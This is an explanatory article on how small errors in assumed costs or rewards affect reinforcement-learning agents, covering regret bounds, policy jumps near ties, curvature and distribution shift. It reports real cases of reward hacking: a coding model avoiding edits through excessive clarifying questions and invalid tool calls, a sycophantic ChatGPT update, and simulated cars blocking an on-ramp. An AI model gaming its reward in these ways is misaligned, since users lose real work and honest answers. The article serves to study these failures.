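# Robustness to cost misspecification: why small errors in assumed costs can produce fragile agents, and how objectives can allow for them

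## Costs, objectives and policies

Robustness to cost misspecification is the degree to which an automated agent still behaves well when its designers have got some of its costs wrong. The agent might be a robot, the control software of a car, or a language model that writes code. Designers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards actions that score well. Points are deducted for each hour of delay or litre of fuel, and many more for a collision. Somebody has to choose these penalties or estimate them from data, and they are seldom exactly right.

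Cursor, which makes a code editor, had this problem with its coding model, Composer. The company trains Composer partly on the reactions of real users and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of this was welcome, since a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

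Leaving out a single cost, the one for work left undone, was enough to cause harm, though many other errors have no noticeable effect. Some of the costs that designers assume will always be wrong, so they need to know when an error matters and what they can do about it.

### The decision problem

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its situation complete enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict the future. The agent takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Training searches for a good policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

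A delivery robot, for example, acts once an hour and has two states, on the road and in the workshop. On the road it can drive fast or slowly. Slow driving earns 8 points an hour and never causes a breakdown. Fast driving earns 10, but one hour in ten ends in a breakdown, and the robot spends the next hour in the workshop, at a cost of 5 points, before it returns to the road.

A cost is a negative reward, so the workshop hour has a reward of −5. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows that motion planners and control engineers use "cost" to mean reward multiplied by −1. Maximising reward is therefore the same problem as minimising cost, and theorems about rewards also hold for costs.

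Rewards arrive at different times. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much the later ones count: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps shrinks a reward to about 35 per cent. The return of a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward that it can expect:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

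Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in his lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the best policies unchanged. Doubling every reward and cost is therefore not an error, and a cost can be wrong only relative to the other numbers in the objective.

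A cost model assigns costs to all states and actions. Cost misspecification is any difference between the cost model the designer assumes and the true one. The assumed model gives the proxy objective, which training optimises. The true model gives the true objective, which the designer would endorse but usually cannot write out in full. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), people usually write a proxy by hand or use an algorithm to infer it from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that designers should often think of a reward function as a proxy rather than as the definition of the task.

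A low return does not by itself show that a policy is bad, because if fuel is expensive enough every policy does poorly. Regret corrects for this. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the gap between a policy and the best policy for the same rewards:

$$\text{Regret}_r(\pi)=\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)$$

A fragile policy is one whose true performance falls sharply when the true costs differ slightly from the assumed ones.

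### Why return is linear in the costs

The formula for the return mixes together the policy, the behaviour of the world and the costs, but the costs come apart from the rest quite easily. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. So the return adds up, over all steps and all state-action pairs, the discounted probability that the agent is at that pair, times the reward there. The reward for a given pair is the same number at every step, which means that one can gather all the terms for that pair and take the reward outside the sum over time. What multiplies it is, up to a constant, the occupancy measure:

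$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

This is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1; Grand-Clément and Karwowski and colleagues leave it out, which changes only the scale. The return then becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The left-hand side is the normalised return, the average reward under the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and on how the world behaves but not on the costs, so for a fixed policy the return is a linear function of the costs.

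Suppose the robot starts on the road, always drives fast, and has a discount factor of 0.9. It spends 91.7 per cent of its discounted time on the road and 8.3 per cent in the workshop. Its normalised return is about $9.17 - 0.083w$, where $w$ is the cost of a workshop hour. At the assumed cost of 5, the return is 8.76, compared with 8 for driving slowly. If a workshop hour really costs 20, the return from driving fast falls to 7.52. Driving slowly still returns 8, so the regret of driving fast is 0.48. Each extra point on the workshop cost lowers the return from driving fast by the same 0.083, whatever the cost was before.

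The same equation gives the error in a policy's score. Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for the proxy reward minus the true reward at one state-action pair. The proxy then misjudges the policy's normalised return by

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)$$

which is an average of the individual errors, weighted by where the policy spends its time. It can never exceed the largest single error. For a policy that somebody fixed in advance, small errors in the costs therefore produce a small error in the normalised return. Training is different, because it chooses the policy by means of those same costs.

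Linearity also makes choosing a policy a simple geometric problem. In any occupancy measure, the discounted time that the agent spends in a state must equal the discounted time that flows into it from the starting point and from other states. Grand-Clément shows that the non-negative vectors satisfying these balance equations are exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can achieve. They form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The robot's polytope is a line segment, with "always fast" at one end, "always slow" at the other, and mixtures of the two in between. The costs set a direction, and the best policies are the points of the polytope farthest in that direction. At least one of these points is always a corner. Much of the theory of cost misspecification starts from this picture.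 Karwowski and colleagues, for instance, note that many of their results depend crucially on it.

### Wrong weights, missing costs and wrong measures

The simplest error is giving the wrong weight to a cost that the objective includes. Knox and colleagues looked for such errors in published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score because the crash penalty was smaller than the reward for the distance covered.

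The remaining two failed a finer test, which converts a crash penalty into a tolerance for risk. Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a completed trip scores 100 and a crash scores $-C$. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability $p$ of completing the trip satisfies

$$0 = 100\,p - C\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{C}{100}$$

The ratio on the left is the number of completed trips for each crash. A penalty of 1,000 looks stern, yet it makes driving worthwhile at one crash for every ten completed trips. By this measure none of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old manages. The most cautious of them would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

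One practical reason to keep penalties light is that an untrained agent penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would address it by starting from a competent policy or by raising the penalty to its full weight as the driving improves. In practice, researchers seem to pick weights by feel. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the trained car drove. Weights that suit one learning algorithm after a short training run may not suit a different algorithm trained for longer.

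Giving a cost the wrong weight doesn't always do harm. In the traffic simulations in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), penalizing lane changes too lightly did harm, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not.

An objective can also omit a cost entirely. Knox and colleagues describe a driving objective that rewards progress but ignores passengers' comfort. The car may accelerate and brake violently because a smoother ride earns no extra reward. Composer's objective also lacked a cost for unwritten code, and Cursor found another missing cost in the same system. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so those examples carried no penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those examples as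 failures.

A missing cost is mathematically the same as a cost with a weight of zero, but a designer who only adjusts the existing weights will never add it. Sometimes an objective includes a cost in only some of the places where it arises. Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors congestion only on its highways and so pushes traffic onto local streets.

The third error is to measure a cost by the wrong quantity. Congestion could mean long commutes or low average speeds, and a designer who cares about commutes may measure speed instead because the two are usually correlated. Language models can be trained on flawed measures too, and even a slight bias in scoring can affect behaviour well beyond its target. OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, using a reward for playful, enthusiastic prose. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026),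 in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company checked, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. This harmless habit then spread to answers without the personality, partly, OpenAI believes, because later training reused the models' own outputs.

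A real error can fit more than one description. An April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One could call the error a wrong weight or, equally, a wrong measure, with users' approval standing in for their benefit.

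### Uncertain costs and uncertain consequences

A designer can also be wrong about how the world responds to actions. If the robot's workshop hour costs more than the designer thought, the cost model is wrong. If fast driving causes more breakdowns than the designer thought, the transition probabilities are wrong. Both mistakes make fast driving look better than it is, but the mathematics differs. Keep the workshop cost at 5 and let $q$ be the probability that an hour of fast driving ends in a breakdown. The normalised return of driving fast is then

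$$\frac{10-4.5\,q}{1+0.9\,q}$$

which is not linear in $q$. Going from 10 to 20 per cent takes off 1.05 points, and going from 20 to 30 per cent takes off a further 0.90. More breakdowns change where the robot spends its time, so the occupancy measure itself moves. For this reason, as Grand-Clément explains, methods that guard against uncertain costs need weaker assumptions than methods that guard against uncertain transitions. When both are uncertain at once, and the reward may depend on the next state, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be computationally intractable.

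Cost misspecification arises when a designer knows how the world responds, or can find out, but is unsure what the results are worth. More observation helps much less here than when the designer is unsure how the world responds. Anyone can learn how often robots break down by watching them, but Regan and Boutilier point out that rewards are impossible to observe directly except in very simple settings. Somebody has to supply them, and people find it very hard to turn their preferences into exact numbers, let alone for every state and action. They also tend to confuse the immediate worth of a state with the worth of what it leads to. The right rewards also vary from user to user, while a robot's breakdown rate usually does not.

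## How a small cost error changes the best policy

Since people can rarely supply exact rewards, a designer needs to know how wrong a cost can be before the agent behaves differently. For the delivery robot, driving fast returns about $9.17-0.083w$, where $w$ is the cost of a workshop hour, and driving slowly returns 8, so the two are equally good when $w$ is about 14.2. The designer assumed that $w$ was 5. If the true cost were 14, driving fast would still be the best policy, so the error of 9 would do no harm. But if the designer had assumed 14.1 and the true cost were 14.3, the robot would always drive fast when it should always drive slowly.

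### Why the best policy jumps

The polytope of occupancy measures explains this pattern. If the direction set by the costs tilts slightly, the same corner usually stays farthest along it. If the direction keeps tilting, a neighbouring corner is eventually equally far along, and at that point both corners and every mixture of them are equally good. Any further tilt makes the neighbour strictly better. The best policy jumps from one corner to the next because the sides of the polytope are flat.

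*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) describes the same geometry in terms of the costs, for linear objectives over any polytope. Each corner has a cell, the set of all cost models that make that corner the best one. Two cells share a wall exactly when an edge of the polytope joins their corners. An error in the costs changes the best corner only if it crosses a wall, and the new corner may be far from the old one. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a very simple example, in which an agent moves along a line and earns a reward of $cx$ at position $x$. The agent should go right when $c$ is positive and left when $c$ is negative, so changing $c$ from 5 to 1 doesn't affect the best policy, but changing it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it.

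The jump also occurs when a courier chooses between routes that differ in two costs, time and wear on the van. Route A takes 4 hours and causes 6 units of wear, route B takes 7.1 hours and causes 3, and route C takes 10 hours and causes none. The cost of a route is its hours plus $w$ times its wear, so $w$ is now the number of hours that one unit of wear is worth.

| Route | Hours | Wear | Cost at $w=0.99$ | Cost at $w=1.01$ |
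|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9.94 | 10.06 |
| B | 7.1 | 3 | 10.07 | 10.13 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

When the weight $w$ is 0.99, the courier's best route is A, the fastest and roughest. Raising $w$ by 2 per cent, to 1.01, changes the best route to C, the slowest and gentlest.

The compromise, B, is never the best route. A courier who tossed a coin each day to choose between A and C would average 7 hours and 3 units of wear, which beats B by 0.1 hours whatever $w$ is. The better of A and C costs no more than this average, so it always beats B too. A courier who doesn't know $w$ and wants to limit the largest possible regret may still choose B. If B took 6.9 hours instead, it would be the best route for $w$ between about 0.967 and 1.033, and the courier would switch from A to B and then from B to C, in two smaller jumps.

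Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps occur in any Markov decision process with a tie, under mild conditions. Suppose several actions tie for best in some state and the policy picks one of them. Xu adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the long-run value of a different tied action, then uses the Bellman equation, which relates an action's value to its immediate reward and the value of what follows, to find the rewards that would produce these new values. They differ from the original rewards by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. An arbitrarily small error in the rewards can therefore break the tie and force the policy to switch.

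Choosing at random among the tied actions does not remove the jump. If a policy divides its choices evenly among ten tied actions and one becomes slightly better, the new best policy always chooses that action, so nine tenths of the probability moves.

A small cost error can make the best policy jump only between actions that are nearly tied. Xu shows, using a standard result, that if no reward changes by more than $e$, the long-run value of taking an action and then behaving optimally changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. An action that trails the best one by more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$ therefore cannot overtake it. If the best action leads by more than that in every state, the best policy does not change.

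### Why a jump can cost very little

The courier's behaviour changes completely, but the loss is tiny. With an assumed $w$ of 0.99 and a true one of 1.01, the courier takes route A at a true cost of 10.06 hours, compared with 10 for route C. The regret is 0.06 hours, or less than four minutes. The best policy switches at the point where the two policies are equally good, so just beyond that point the old one is only slightly worse.

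This reasoning leads to a general bound. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the assumed one, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ at every state-action pair. Write $U_r(\pi)$ for the normalised return of a policy $\pi$ under $r$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward, and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy under the assumed one. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
U_r(\pi^*) &\le U_{\hat r}(\pi^*) + e\\
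&\le U_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) + e\\
&\le U_r(\hat\pi) + 2e
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines hold because the error in a fixed policy's normalised return is never larger than the largest error in the rewards. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the assumed reward. The regret is therefore at most $2e$, or $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted return. This bound holds regardless of the number of states, how the world behaves or how much the two policies differ.

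The factor of 2 is the smallest possible without further assumptions. If two actions have true rewards that differ by slightly less than $2e$, errors of $e$ in opposite directions can reverse their order, and the agent then loses almost $2e$ at every step.

In most cases, though, the regret is well below the bound. The error of 0.02 in $w$ changes the cost of route A by 0.12 and doesn't affect the cost of route C, so $e$ is 0.12 and the bound is 0.24, four times the actual regret. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues give the exact regret when an error crosses a single wall as the distance from the true costs to the wall times the distance between the two corners. For the courier, the true $w$ is 0.01 past the tie and the routes differ by 6 units of wear, so the regret is 0.06.

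The assumed costs do not appear in that product. A courier who assumed that $w$ was 0.5 would also take route A and lose 0.06, although the error is 25 times as large. If the robot's workshop hour really costs 20 points, the true cost is 5.8 points past the tie, and each point matters for 8.3 per cent of the time, so the regret is 5.8 × 0.083 = 0.48. The uniform bound is 30, because the assumed cost is wrong by 15.

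Control theorists have proved similar bounds for much larger problems. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity in Wasserstein Regular MDPs* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) covers problems with infinitely many states and actions, provided that the costs are bounded and vary continuously. If no cost is wrong by more than $e$, the lowest achievable discounted cost changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and a policy designed for the wrong costs exceeds the true optimum by at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. Zhou and colleagues credit both results to earlier work and extend the analysis to an agent that minimises its long-run average cost, without discounting, where the regret is at most $2e$ under extra conditions. One version requires every action in every state to have some minimum chance of restarting the process from a common distribution, so that the effect of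 the starting point fades over time.

These proofs require the costs to be continuous but not the policies, so the guarantees hold even where the best policy changes abruptly. Errors in the assumed transition probabilities can do more harm than errors in the costs, because their term in the same bounds depends on the long-run costs of the states the agent might reach, which can themselves grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

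The bounds limit the loss in return but not the change in behaviour. Xu argues that limiting the loss is enough in chess or Go, where only the result counts, but not for a language model, whose output is itself the product. A user may mind an abrupt change of style even if the reward model gives the old and new answers nearly equal scores.

The bounds also don't help much when the objective omits a cost, because $e$ is then as large as the missing cost. Suppose that route A runs past a hospital and the objective omits the harm from noise, which is worth 2 hours. At $w=0.99$, A appears better than C by 0.06 but is actually worse by 1.94. The second decimal place of $w$ now determines whether the chosen route passes the hospital. A jump is harmless only when the two policies are nearly equal under the true objective as well as the assumed one.

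### How scale and time enlarge the loss

The courier could lose only a little because the routes differ by just 6 units of wear. The loss can be much larger for an agent that decides how many units of a product a factory should make, up to a maximum of $X$. Each unit sells for 1.00. The designer assumes that a unit costs 0.99 to make, but it really costs 1.01. At the assumed cost, every unit earns a profit of 0.01, so the agent produces $X$ units. At the true cost, every unit loses 0.01, so the best output is zero and the regret is $0.01X$. The same error of 0.02 in the unit cost therefore produces a regret of 1 if the factory can make 100 units, and 10,000 if it can make a million.

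This is consistent with the bound, because $e$ measures the error in the reward for a whole action. The action here is "make $X$ units", whose reward is wrong by $0.02X$. A designer who thinks of the error as 2 per cent of a unit cost will badly underestimate $e$. If the factory had no maximum output, the assumed profit would increase with output without limit, and no best policy would exist. Limits on quantities therefore provide some robustness, even if they were set for another reason.

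A longer horizon has a similar effect. Increasing the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 10 to 100, so the bound on total regret grows from $20e$ to $200e$. On the normalised scale the bound stays at $2e$, and if the same choice recurs at every step, a longer horizon arguably just adds up more instances of the same small loss.

A long horizon can also change which action is best when an immediate cost competes with a lasting benefit. Suppose an agent can give up some points once to install a part that the designer believes will save 0.02 points at every step, starting immediately, but that actually saves nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$ the assumed savings are worth $0.02/0.1=0.2$ points, so the agent will give up to 0.2 points for the part. At $\gamma=0.99$ they are worth 2 points, so the agent will give up to ten times as much for the same useless part. An error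 too small to notice at any one step can therefore lead the agent to take a large and perhaps irreversible action.

### Curvature as a source of robustness

Factories seldom make a constant profit on every extra unit. Machines wear faster under heavy use, overtime is expensive, and the last customers pay less than the first. A simple way to represent this is to subtract a term that grows with the square of the output:

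$$(p-c)\,x-\frac{k}{2}x^2$$

Here $p$ is the price, $c$ the unit cost, $x$ the output and $k$ the curvature, meaning how quickly the return on an extra unit falls. The best output is the one at which an extra unit adds nothing, $x=(p-c)/k$. If the assumed unit cost is too low by $d$, the agent produces $d/k$ units too many. At the peak of the curve the slope is zero, so the first few surplus units cost almost nothing. The loss is

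$$\text{Regret}=\frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{d}{k}\right)^2=\frac{d^2}{2k}$$

With a price of 1.10, a true unit cost of 1.00, an assumed unit cost of 0.98 and a curvature of 0.01, the agent makes 12 units instead of 10. Its true payoff is 0.48 instead of 0.50, a regret of 0.02. Halving the error in the assumed unit cost would cut the regret to a quarter, 0.005.

The factory that sells at 1.00 also does much better with the same curvature. When the agent assumes a unit cost of 0.99, it now makes one unit instead of running at full capacity. It loses 0.015 whether its capacity is a hundred units or a million.

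Curvature has to be strong enough to keep the loss small. At $k=0.0001$, the first of these two agents would make 1,200 units instead of 1,000 and lose 2 points, a hundred times as much as before. As $k$ approaches zero, the loss in the formula grows without bound, and only the factory's capacity limits it. A linear objective is also sometimes better. At a price of 1.10, an agent with a linear payoff would produce as much as it could under either cost estimate and lose nothing. Small cost errors do no harm under a linear objective away from a tie, but they can cause abrupt failures near one. A curved objective avoids these ties, though the agent usually loses a little from any error.

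Curvature often comes from the task itself. If a courier had a great many routes, and each further unit of wear avoided took more time than the last, the courier would move gradually from rough roads to gentle ones as $w$ rose. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering, penalizes squared deviations and squared control effort. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier finding that, for this problem, the loss from using a slightly wrong model shrinks with the square of the error.

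Designers can also add curvature that the task lacks. One common method is entropy regularisation, which pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy then gives every action some probability, and better actions more. A number $\alpha$, the temperature, sets how evenly it spreads them. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than $e$, the share of probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

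$$\frac{e}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

so the policy no longer jumps. The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula gives less than 1 only if the rewards are accurate to within 0.002. Above that it rules nothing out, since the share could never exceed 1 anyway.

In the courier example, regularisation makes the policy much steadier but does not ensure low regret. At a temperature of 0.1, the courier takes route A on 55 per cent of days if $w$ is 0.99 and on 30 per cent if it is 1.01, whereas without regularisation the courier would switch from always taking it to never taking it. On 15 per cent of days the courier takes route B, which is never best. When the designer assumes 0.99 and the true value is 1.01, the average regret is 0.052 hours a day, only slightly less than the 0.06 from always taking route A. When the designer correctly assumes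 1.01, randomising still produces an average regret of 0.038 hours a day, while always choosing the best route would produce none. Xu accepts that the method gives up some performance, and adds that a language model trained this way may give a noticeable probability to subtly flawed answers whose scores are close to the best.

### How often the costs lie near a tie

Linear payoffs, unbounded quantities and long horizons all increase the loss from ending up on the wrong side of a tie. A small error is more likely to lead there when the true costs are close to a tie. For a single agent with a single task, the designer can sometimes calculate this distance, as with the robot's 14.2 points. If the costs vary from one task to the next, the risk depends on how many of the tasks fall near a tie.

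Suppose the courier's $w$ varies from job to job and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, while the courier's estimate is always 0.02 too low. The estimate leads to the wrong route only when the true $w$ is between 1.00 and 1.02, which happens on 2 per cent of jobs. Regret averages 0.06 on those jobs and 0.0012 over all jobs. Doubling the error to 0.04 doubles both the share of bad jobs and the average regret on them, so the overall average rises fourfold, to 0.0048. Averaging over many jobs thus has an effect similar to curvature, even though the objective for each job is linear and the choice of route changes abruptly.

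Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove this for linear objectives in general. Let $q$ be the true costs, which vary with a smooth probability density $p(q)$, and let $\varepsilon h(q)$ be the error in estimating them. For small $\varepsilon$ the average regret is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_{W}\int_{W}\frac{p(q)}{\lVert d_W\rVert}\left(d_W^{\top}h(q)\right)^2 dq$$

The sum runs over the walls $W$, each integral runs along one wall, and $d_W$ is the vector between the two corners whose cells meet there. Regret is therefore high when many tasks have costs near a wall, when the corners on either side are far apart, and when the error points across the wall. An error that runs along a wall, such as one that inflates every cost by the same percentage, causes no regret.

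The researchers tested the law on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, with two million random cost vectors for each. Regret grew as the error raised to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the predicted 2, but departed from the law as the errors became large. They also used the formula to identify which uncertainties in Californian electricity prices could change the schedule of a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. Allocating more of a fixed simulation budget to those uncertainties cut regret by 30.8 per cent compared with an even split.

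The law depends on the costs being spread out, with no cluster at a tie. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, show how much this matters when a designer estimates costs from data. Apart from logarithmic terms, their bound on regret shrinks with the number of observations $n$ as

$$n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is no longer a temperature but a measure of how rare near-ties are. At $\alpha=0$, with no limit on near-ties, eight times as much data cuts the bound to about 35 per cent of its former value. At $\alpha=1$ the same data cuts it to 25 per cent.

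Near-ties may be usual in language models. Xu points out that a question usually has many good answers, and that a reward for correctness alone scores them the same. A short chain of reasoning and a rambling one tie if both end in the right answer. Xu suggests that such ties explain some of the sudden changes in style and instruction-following that developers see after small changes to a reward. This is plausible, though much of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting experiments that other groups ran for other purposes. The theorems also describe exactly optimal policies, and a model trained for a limited time from a particular starting point may be far from optimal.

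Designers can deliberately break ties between equally good answers. For example, a length penalty makes the shortest correct answer the best one, even if the penalty is far smaller than the reward for a correct answer. An unintended bias can also break ties. An answer that mentions a goblin is often about as good as one that does not, which may be why a slight bias toward goblins in OpenAI's reward for playful prose was enough to make its models mention them so frequently.

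## Errors that are small on average and large where the agent goes

The bound of $2e$ on regret depends on $e$, the largest error in the assumed costs at any state-action pair. Designers rarely know this number, because finding it would require comparing assumed and true costs everywhere, including in situations that have never come up. They can instead check that the proxy gives sensible scores to some ordinary behaviour, such as recordings of human drivers or answers from an existing language model. This measures the average error on that behaviour, but training then produces an agent that may behave quite differently.

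Pan and colleagues found a clear case in a traffic simulation where self-driving cars merge onto a highway full of human drivers. They trained the policy to maximize average speed, as a proxy for minimizing commuting time. The policy learned to stop its cars on the on-ramp and keep them there. This raised average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down to let anyone in.

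Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a check against human driving would have missed the problem. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this case to argue that theories that assume a single limit on a proxy's error everywhere do not fit many realistic failures. A proxy can be accurate in the situations people normally encounter and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount elsewhere.

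### From average error to the new policy's error

Let the reference policy be the source of the ordinary behaviour, with occupancy measure $d^{\text{ref}}$. As before, $\Delta(s,a)$ is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)^2}$$

The proxy misjudges the normalised return of a new policy $\pi$ by $\sum d^\pi\Delta$. To relate this to $\rho$, multiply and divide each term by $\sqrt{d^{\text{ref}}}$, which is possible as long as the reference policy at least occasionally visits every pair that $\pi$ visits:

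$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi\Delta=\sum_{s,a}\left(\sqrt{d^{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right)\left(\frac{d^\pi}{\sqrt{d^{\text{ref}}}}\right)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is never larger than the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. So

$$\left|\sum_{s,a} d^\pi\Delta\right|\;\le\;\rho\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{(d^\pi)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}}}\;=\;\rho\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

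where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the reference policy's:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(d^\pi-d^{\text{ref}}\right)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}}$$

Expanding the square gives $\sum (d^\pi)^2/d^{\text{ref}}-1$, because both occupancy measures sum to 1. The divergence is zero when the two policies divide their time identically and very large when the new policy spends much of its time where the reference policy spends almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to prove a related bound for proxies that correlate with the true reward on reference behaviour.

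Suppose the proxy is right except at one state-action pair, where it overstates the reward by 100, and the reference policy visits that pair once in 10,000 steps. The mean absolute error is 0.01, which most designers would accept, and $\rho$ is 1. The table gives the actual error and the bound for policies that spend different amounts of time at the faulty pair and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

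| Share of time at the faulty pair | Error in the policy's score, per step | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (reference policy) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.04 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If the agent stays at the pair permanently, $1+\chi^2$ is 10,000 and the bound equals the error, so no tighter bound is possible from $\rho$ and $\chi^2$ alone. Whether the agent stays there depends on the other rewards. If every other step earns 0 and this one has a true reward of −99 but a proxy reward of +1, an agent that maximizes the proxy will stay there and lose 99 points at every step.

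A longer test on ordinary behaviour gives little protection. A sample of 10,000 independent steps from the reference policy has a 37 per cent chance of missing the faulty pair. If the pair appears once, the designer may well mistake its odd score for noise.

The sign of the error also matters, although the bound doesn't depend on it. If the proxy understated the reward at the pair by 100, the average error would be just as small, but the agent would avoid the pair and would lose something only if the pair was worth visiting. Training steers the agent toward places where the proxy overstates the reward, whereas an agent that entered unfamiliar situations at random would encounter both overestimates and underestimates.

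The same three-step argument that gave the uniform bound also limits how far training can take an agent below the reference policy. The best policy under the proxy scores at least as well on the proxy as the reference policy does, so its true return can be lower by at most

$$\rho\left(1+\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\right)$$

per step. A designer can reduce this either by making the proxy more accurate on ordinary behaviour or by keeping the agent close to that behaviour. Accuracy alone gives no guarantee, because $\chi^2$ has no upper limit when the reference policy's visits to some pairs can be arbitrarily rare.

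Language models raise the same problem. Developers often train a reward model, which learns to score answers, on samples from an existing model. They then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The ideal new policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's score, and the temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that a small prediction error on the original answers does not by itself guarantee that the new policy performs well, because the exponential can amplify mild errors among high-scoring answers.

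The amplification can grow abruptly as the temperature falls. Suppose that all answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one in 10,000 of them too high by 1 point. The trained model gives these answers 1.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and 69 per cent of the time at 0.1. In a simplified mathematical model of reward learning, Higuchi and colleagues derive a range of acceptable temperatures, since lowering the temperature increases reward but also magnifies the reward model's errors. The range shrinks when the reward model's own training relies on an imperfect proxy.

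### Costs left out of a shared budget

So far the faulty pair has been an arbitrary spot where the proxy is wrong. When the objective omits a cost, training tends to create such spots, because the agent can usually do better on what the objective includes by taking resources from what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically.

In the model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and their true utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent then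 changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

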